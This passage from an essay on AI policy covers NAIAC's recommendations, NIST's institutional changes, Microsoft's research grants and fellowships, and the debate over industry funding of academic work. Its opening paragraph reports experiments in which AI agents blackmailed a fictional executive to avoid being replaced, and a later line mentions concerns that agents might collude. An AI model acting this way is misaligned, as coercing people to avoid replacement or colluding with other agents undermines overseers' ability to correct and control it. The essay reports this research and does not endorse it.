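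In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The following month the company reported experiments in which models from several developers acted as agents inside fictional companies, and some blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. The safeguards were a precaution, and the researchers had designed the blackmail scenarios to leave the models few other options. Neither result proves that a catastrophe is likely, but both are based on observations of real systems rather than speculation.

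The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international evidence review chaired by Bengio, supports NAIAC's complaint that the science of measurement is young. According to the report, systematic tests of AI agents' reliability are limited and lack common standards. Some researchers worry that agents might collude or all fail in the same way, but there is little evidence on this. Some faults may also appear only in real use, so tests before release would miss them.

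It is therefore out of date to call the risk of misuse "largely speculative". The phrase is more accurate for loss of control, where researchers have seen some worrying behaviour in experiments but still rely on argument to link it to a catastrophe.

The sociotechnical testing that NAIAC favoured could provide better evidence on misuse. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) sets out a measure called harmful capability uplift, which concerns the malicious tasks a person can accomplish with an AI system's help. Measuring uplift requires studying people and models together. Such research is useful to those worried about catastrophe and those worried about neglected social context, so the two concerns compete less than the October 2023 statement implied.

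### What became of the advice

NAIAC had addressed its first recommendation to the AI Safety Institute, which NIST renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, dropping the word "safety". NIST later renamed the institute's consortium of outside organisations the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, as FedScoop reported in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The consortium was to keep some of its earlier work but change its scope, according to FedScoop's *A federal AI consortium reemerges with a new name*. NIST's deputy director, Craig Burkhardt, presented its work on measurement as a way to encourage innovation.

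NAIAC's emphasis also changed. On 28 January 2025, eight days after Donald Trump returned to office, it approved a draft report with ten priorities for his administration. According to MeriTalk, a government technology publication, these included the workforce, education, health and law enforcement, but not safety, although the committee did propose a framework for testing and assessing AI models. The report was partly intended to open a dialogue with the administration's AI leadership, according to Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025).

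It is unclear whether the committee is still active. NIST's undated page *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* lists no upcoming meetings. The administration has terminated or suspended more than 100 federal advisory committees, according to NPR's *Trump cuts target federal advisory boards* (2026), but that total does not show whether NAIAC was one of them. A House hearing in January 2026 was meant to inform work on reauthorising the 2020 Act behind the committee, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026).

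The call for research has fared better, because NIST still funds work on sociotechnical evaluation. In the NIST-funded paper *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) asked financial services specialists how their sector uses AI. These uses included writing credit memos and supporting call-centre staff. The team then used a language model to expand them into 107 detailed test scenarios, and people reviewed the results at each stage. They also describe ARIA, a recent NIST evaluation that combined model testing, red teaming and field testing. This is close to what NAIAC had recommended, but NIST might well have done it without the committee's advice.

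### Llorens on benefits and risks

Llorens discussed the benefits and risks of AI in a radio interview on The 21st Show, but only a summary is available in writing. The summary, *Creating and using AI responsibly*, describes his path from studying engineering at the University of Illinois, through a music career that took him on tour to Japan and Europe, to Microsoft. It quotes nothing he said about benefits or risks, so it does not show whether he agrees with the committee.

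Elsewhere he has been more specific about benefits, such as faster research on new materials and drugs. The closest he has come to discussing catastrophic risk was in March 2023, when he told Sébastien Bubeck that a system that begins to pursue goals needs serious guardrails. That remark relates to the danger Bengio described to the committee five months later, but Llorens did not say how likely he thought it was or how soon it might come. He also spoke of such systems as a future possibility. They are now on sale, and he has not said in any known remarks whether their guardrails are good enough.

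## Grants and fellowships for outside researchers

On 30 January 2024, Llorens announced that Microsoft would fund some research on sociotechnical evaluation, four months before NAIAC asked the government to fund such work. He was closing the first Research Forum, a Microsoft event at which he had also moderated the panel on evaluation. Llorens, Wallach and Massiceti presented two programmes in *Research Forum*, one of fellowships and one of grants. Llorens said that as AI accelerates, it is more important than ever to engage "across disciplines, organizations, and geographies".

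He did not explain why speed makes outside help more important. One plausible reason is that a company releasing products quickly has less time to learn how people unlike its own staff will use them, as Microsoft had found with Bing Chat.

### The conversation with Peter Lee

Ten months earlier, Llorens had described the aim behind such programmes to Peter Lee, then head of Microsoft Research. In the *AI Frontiers* episode that Microsoft Research (2023) published that March, he said they shared a commitment to creating opportunities for research to have "the maximum benefit to society", which was one reason he had found the move to Microsoft exciting.

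Lee compared GPT-4 to a doctor's brain in a box and asked how anyone could validate it for medical use. Llorens replied that passing a licensing exam would not be enough. Examiners can make assumptions about a person's intelligence that the exam doesn't test, but those assumptions may be wrong for a machine. He expected research on testing and assurance to be "at least as interesting" as creating the models.

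Other opinions in the episode are Lee's alone. He thought it would be a mistake for regulators to impose rules on GPT-4 in medicine so early. He wanted the medical profession to write its own guidelines while universities studied how to validate such systems. He also said that "responsible AI" no longer seemed a good name for a field that had to consider job losses and new digital divides. Lee mentioned that Llorens had opinions about the name, but Llorens did not give them.

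### How the programmes worked

In the AI & Society Fellows programme, Microsoft researchers set the questions and outside scholars applied to work on them for a year starting in February 2024. Microsoft Research's *AI & Society Fellows* (2023) invited people from outside core computer science who had, or were studying for, the highest degree in their field. Microsoft gave each fellow's institution a single unrestricted gift of $45,000 in the United States or Canada, or $15,000 in the other regions it listed.

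Microsoft Research's list of *AI & Society Fellows* has 24 fellows working on 13 questions, on subjects including copyright, drug regulation and the effects of AI on workplaces. Seventeen are listed under the United States and two under African countries, so the first cohort was more diverse in discipline than in geography.

Hanna Wallach led work on one of the questions, how to measure the harms of AI systems with sociotechnical methods. Both of her fellows, Abigail Jacobs and Angelina Wang, later co-wrote the 2025 paper with her and other colleagues that treated evaluation as a social science problem. That is a substantial result for a small programme, although the fellowship may not have been the only reason they collaborated.

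In April 2023, Microsoft launched Accelerate Foundation Models Research (AFMR), which gave academic teams access to large models through Azure, its cloud computing service. The program's three goals were to align AI with human values, improve people's interactions with AI through sociotechnical research, and speed up discovery in the natural sciences. One branch was for American universities that serve mainly minority students. Microsoft offered each successful applicant $20,000 in Azure credits and $50,000 in unrestricted money, based on a two-page proposal (Microsoft, 2024). Microsoft Research's *Announcing recipients of the AFMR Minority Serving Institutions grant* reports that the first round had ten recipients.

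Llorens said in January 2024 that AFMR was supporting nearly 200 projects at 80 institutions. Microsoft's *AI ‘for all’* reports 200 projects in 15 countries, and the company's 2024 annual report, quoted in Microsoft Research's *News and awards*, mentions only "hundreds of projects". Microsoft Research's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research* (2023), last modified in December 2025, has the latest list of collaborators, with about 120 entries, including at least one duplicate. The list includes seven institutions in India, only one in Africa (the University of Pretoria) and none in Latin America.

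AFMR has since ended, according to an undated notice on Microsoft Research's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*. Its successor, the Agentic AI Research and Innovation initiative, focuses on AI agents. Microsoft published dates for only one AI & Society cohort, whose year ended in February 2025. A broader Microsoft Research fellowship for 2026 has a theme on AI's impact on society and includes a project on AI tools for creative workers, with a fellow based in Namibia and three Microsoft researchers as its leads. It is unclear whether Microsoft meant this fellowship to replace the AI & Society programme.

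### Image generators in Bangladesh

Llorens's announcement included a video about one fellowship. Syed Ishtiaque Ahmed, a University of Toronto computer scientist from Bangladesh, was to work with Daniela Massiceti of Microsoft Research on tools that generate pictures from written descriptions. Ahmed explained that these tools learn mostly from Western images, so their pictures look Western even when a user wants a Bangladeshi scene. He wanted to find out exactly where the system was broken and work with local people on a better one.

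Mim, Nandi, Khan and Ahmed had already described some of the faults in an earlier study. They reported that the generators failed to produce local forms of art and architecture, handled nuances of language poorly and misrepresented the diversity of the population. Massiceti said Ahmed's earlier fieldwork with Bangladeshi artists and designers would help drive the project.

Microsoft Research set three objectives for fellows working on this question: to analyse how well generative AI works in the Global South (broadly, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America), to design and validate improvements, and to write a multi-year research plan.

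The main published result is in *Collective Agency in Art-making*, a 2025 conference paper by Safir, Tahsin and colleagues. Ahmed co-wrote it, as did Cecily Morrison, a Microsoft researcher assigned to the same question, but Massiceti did not. The paper lists funding from the Microsoft fellowship, a Google award and the School of Cities.

The team worked with 45 people between March and December 2024. Twenty-six students, architects and designers attended workshops, and five rickshaw painters took part in two group discussions. The team also interviewed 14 artists who decorate hands with henna or paint *alpana*, traditional patterns on floors and streets. The researchers explained how image generators learn from existing pictures, then asked what the artists thought of the tools and of the use of their work as training data.

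Architecture students said the generated trees had foreign-looking leaves and the houses did not feel like home. The rickshaw painters were less concerned with appearance. They paint in three or four layers and change the design to suit the available paint, and one said AI might copy the look of his work but not the texture this process produces. Alpana artists described painting as a neighbourhood event, with music, refreshments and volunteers who redirect traffic.

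Safir and colleagues conclude that these artists have *collective agency*, the capacity of a community to act together towards shared goals. Copyright law usually assumes an individual creator who can consent to the use of a work and collect payment. The researchers argue that this assumption does not suit a tradition that belongs to a community. They propose that AI developers obtain collective consent before training on traditional art, and that artists bargain as a group. They also suggest controls to limit how far a generator blends styles, and tools that let several people create an image together and that record each person's contribution.

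The evidence for collective ownership is mixed. One rickshaw painter, given the pseudonym Jamal, complained that "stealing has become a business" and wanted anyone who liked his work to commission it, which is close to an ordinary demand for payment. The researchers also recruited through their own contacts and gave workshop participants invented stories to discuss, including one about an artist who discovers that a website has trained AI on her pictures without permission. Such stories help people discuss an unfamiliar technology, but they may also prompt particular worries.

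The project met part of the first of Microsoft's objectives. It describes some failures in detail but does not measure how often they occur or compare one generator with another. Its proposals for the second objective have not been tested, and the authors say the technical details need more work. No research plan from the project appears to be public.

There is also no public evidence that the study changed a product. The paper reports no such change and Microsoft has not announced one, although Massiceti had told prospective collaborators that research with Microsoft had "real potential" to influence services used by millions of people.

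Microsoft researchers have gone on to study the related problem of measurement. Johnson, Hamna and colleagues (2025), including Massiceti and Morrison, argued that the usual ways of checking scores for generated images fail for marginalised communities, partly because only members of the community can judge many of the pictures. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) reports a test of a remedy with three disability organisations, two in Kenya and one in the United States. The researchers asked a representative of each community to rate 300 generated images from 1 to 5, then trained a model to predict the ratings. The model agreed with the ratings significantly better than standard measures did, but it was unreliable for one community that supplied fewer ratings.

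This method could turn a complaint such as "the houses don't feel like home" into a score that a developer could track. Its weaknesses are that one person's ratings stand for a whole community and that the researchers removed the most offensive images beforehand. The study did not include Bangladesh and does not attribute the method to Ahmed's fellowship.

### Whose preferences shape a model

Developers adjust language models using people's ratings of the models' answers. In an AFMR project at the University of Oxford, Hannah Rose Kirk and Scott Hale reviewed 95 papers and found that these ratings usually come from small groups who do not represent the wider population. Kirk told Microsoft that models therefore follow the values of "an incredibly narrow subset" of their users.

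The Oxford team surveyed 1,500 people from 75 countries about what they wanted from a language model, then had them talk to several models and rate the replies. Kirk and colleagues published the results as *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models. They found that the models' ranking could change depending on which group of people rated them. A developer who asks only Americans which model is best may therefore choose one that people elsewhere like less.

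This is relevant to Llorens's earlier question to Wallach about conflicts between a society's norms and one user's preferences. The dataset shows where preferences differ and who holds them, but a developer must still decide which to follow.

### Counting projects and measuring benefit

Microsoft describes the reach of AFMR mainly by counting projects, institutions and countries. These counts measure how widely the company distributed access to its models, but not how many projects finished, how many of the resulting tools are in use, or whether the research benefited people outside universities. Microsoft Research's *Agentic AI Research and Innovation* calls AFMR "a meaningful step forward" and says its projects help shape understanding of AI's role in society, but offers no measure of either.

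Some projects did study real use. At KAIST, a South Korean university, 213 students learning English used a chatbot that answered questions about their essays but would not write them. Researchers recorded the students' questions and the revisions that followed, and found that many students treated the chatbot as an intelligent peer. Microsoft does not mention in its account whether the students' English improved.

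Llorens's point about the prevalence and severity of harms applies to benefits too. A few successful projects show that grants can do good, but not how often or how much. A full assessment would be difficult, because research can take years to have an effect and a product team may change its mind for many reasons. It would also be out of proportion to a gift of $15,000. Microsoft could still publish a count of the projects that led to a paper, a tool in regular use or a change in one of its products.

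### The dispute over company money

Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla made an early case against company funding in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), which compared large technology companies with the tobacco industry. They argued that both industries used research grants to appear socially responsible, influence the questions scientists ask and find sympathetic academics. At the four North American universities they examined, more than half of the computer scientists whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies. The comparison has limits because tobacco companies paid for research to cast doubt on known harms. Taking a company's money also does not prove that a scientist's conclusions changed.

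Later studies found that industry's role had grown. Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues, in *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), analysed about 78,000 papers on language technology and found that industry's presence among authors rose by 180 per cent between 2017 and 2022. Nur Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. These figures show dependence, which makes influence possible, but they do not measure how much company money changes academics' conclusions.

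The Bangladesh paper is evidence against the crudest version of the criticism. It received money from Microsoft and Google and has a Microsoft employee among its authors, yet it accuses large technology companies of creating and amplifying injustice and of collecting personal data to train AI for their own profit. In its call for fellows, Microsoft had also invited uncomfortable work on copyright in training data and on the gap between companies' responsible AI principles and their practice.

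Influence over the choice of subject is harder to rule out, and it can affect which findings exist even if no one suppresses any. Microsoft set the fellows' questions and selected the people to answer them. None of the 13 titles mentions the company's decisions to release products or its market power. Microsoft's main programme for academics moved to agents when the company's interest did.

Microsoft replies that universities could not otherwise do the work. Academic researchers often wait for shared computers that may be too weak to run large models. Evelyne Viegas, who helped lead AFMR, told Microsoft that there is "really a need for industry to open up capacity for academia". She added that academics' different viewpoints could shape what the company does. The 96 per cent figure supports her claim that academics need access. Scholars who refuse all company help may be unable to study the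 systems that most people use, which would leave even more of the research on harm to the companies themselves.

But the reply only justifies access, which the company could give without choosing the questions or the researchers. The access was also partial. Microsoft's descriptions of AFMR mention models and cloud credits, but not records of how customers use its products. After Bing Chat launched, such records showed what the tests had missed. Public funding of the kind NAIAC recommended would let someone other than the company choose the research, but academics would still need the company's permission to study its private models and records.
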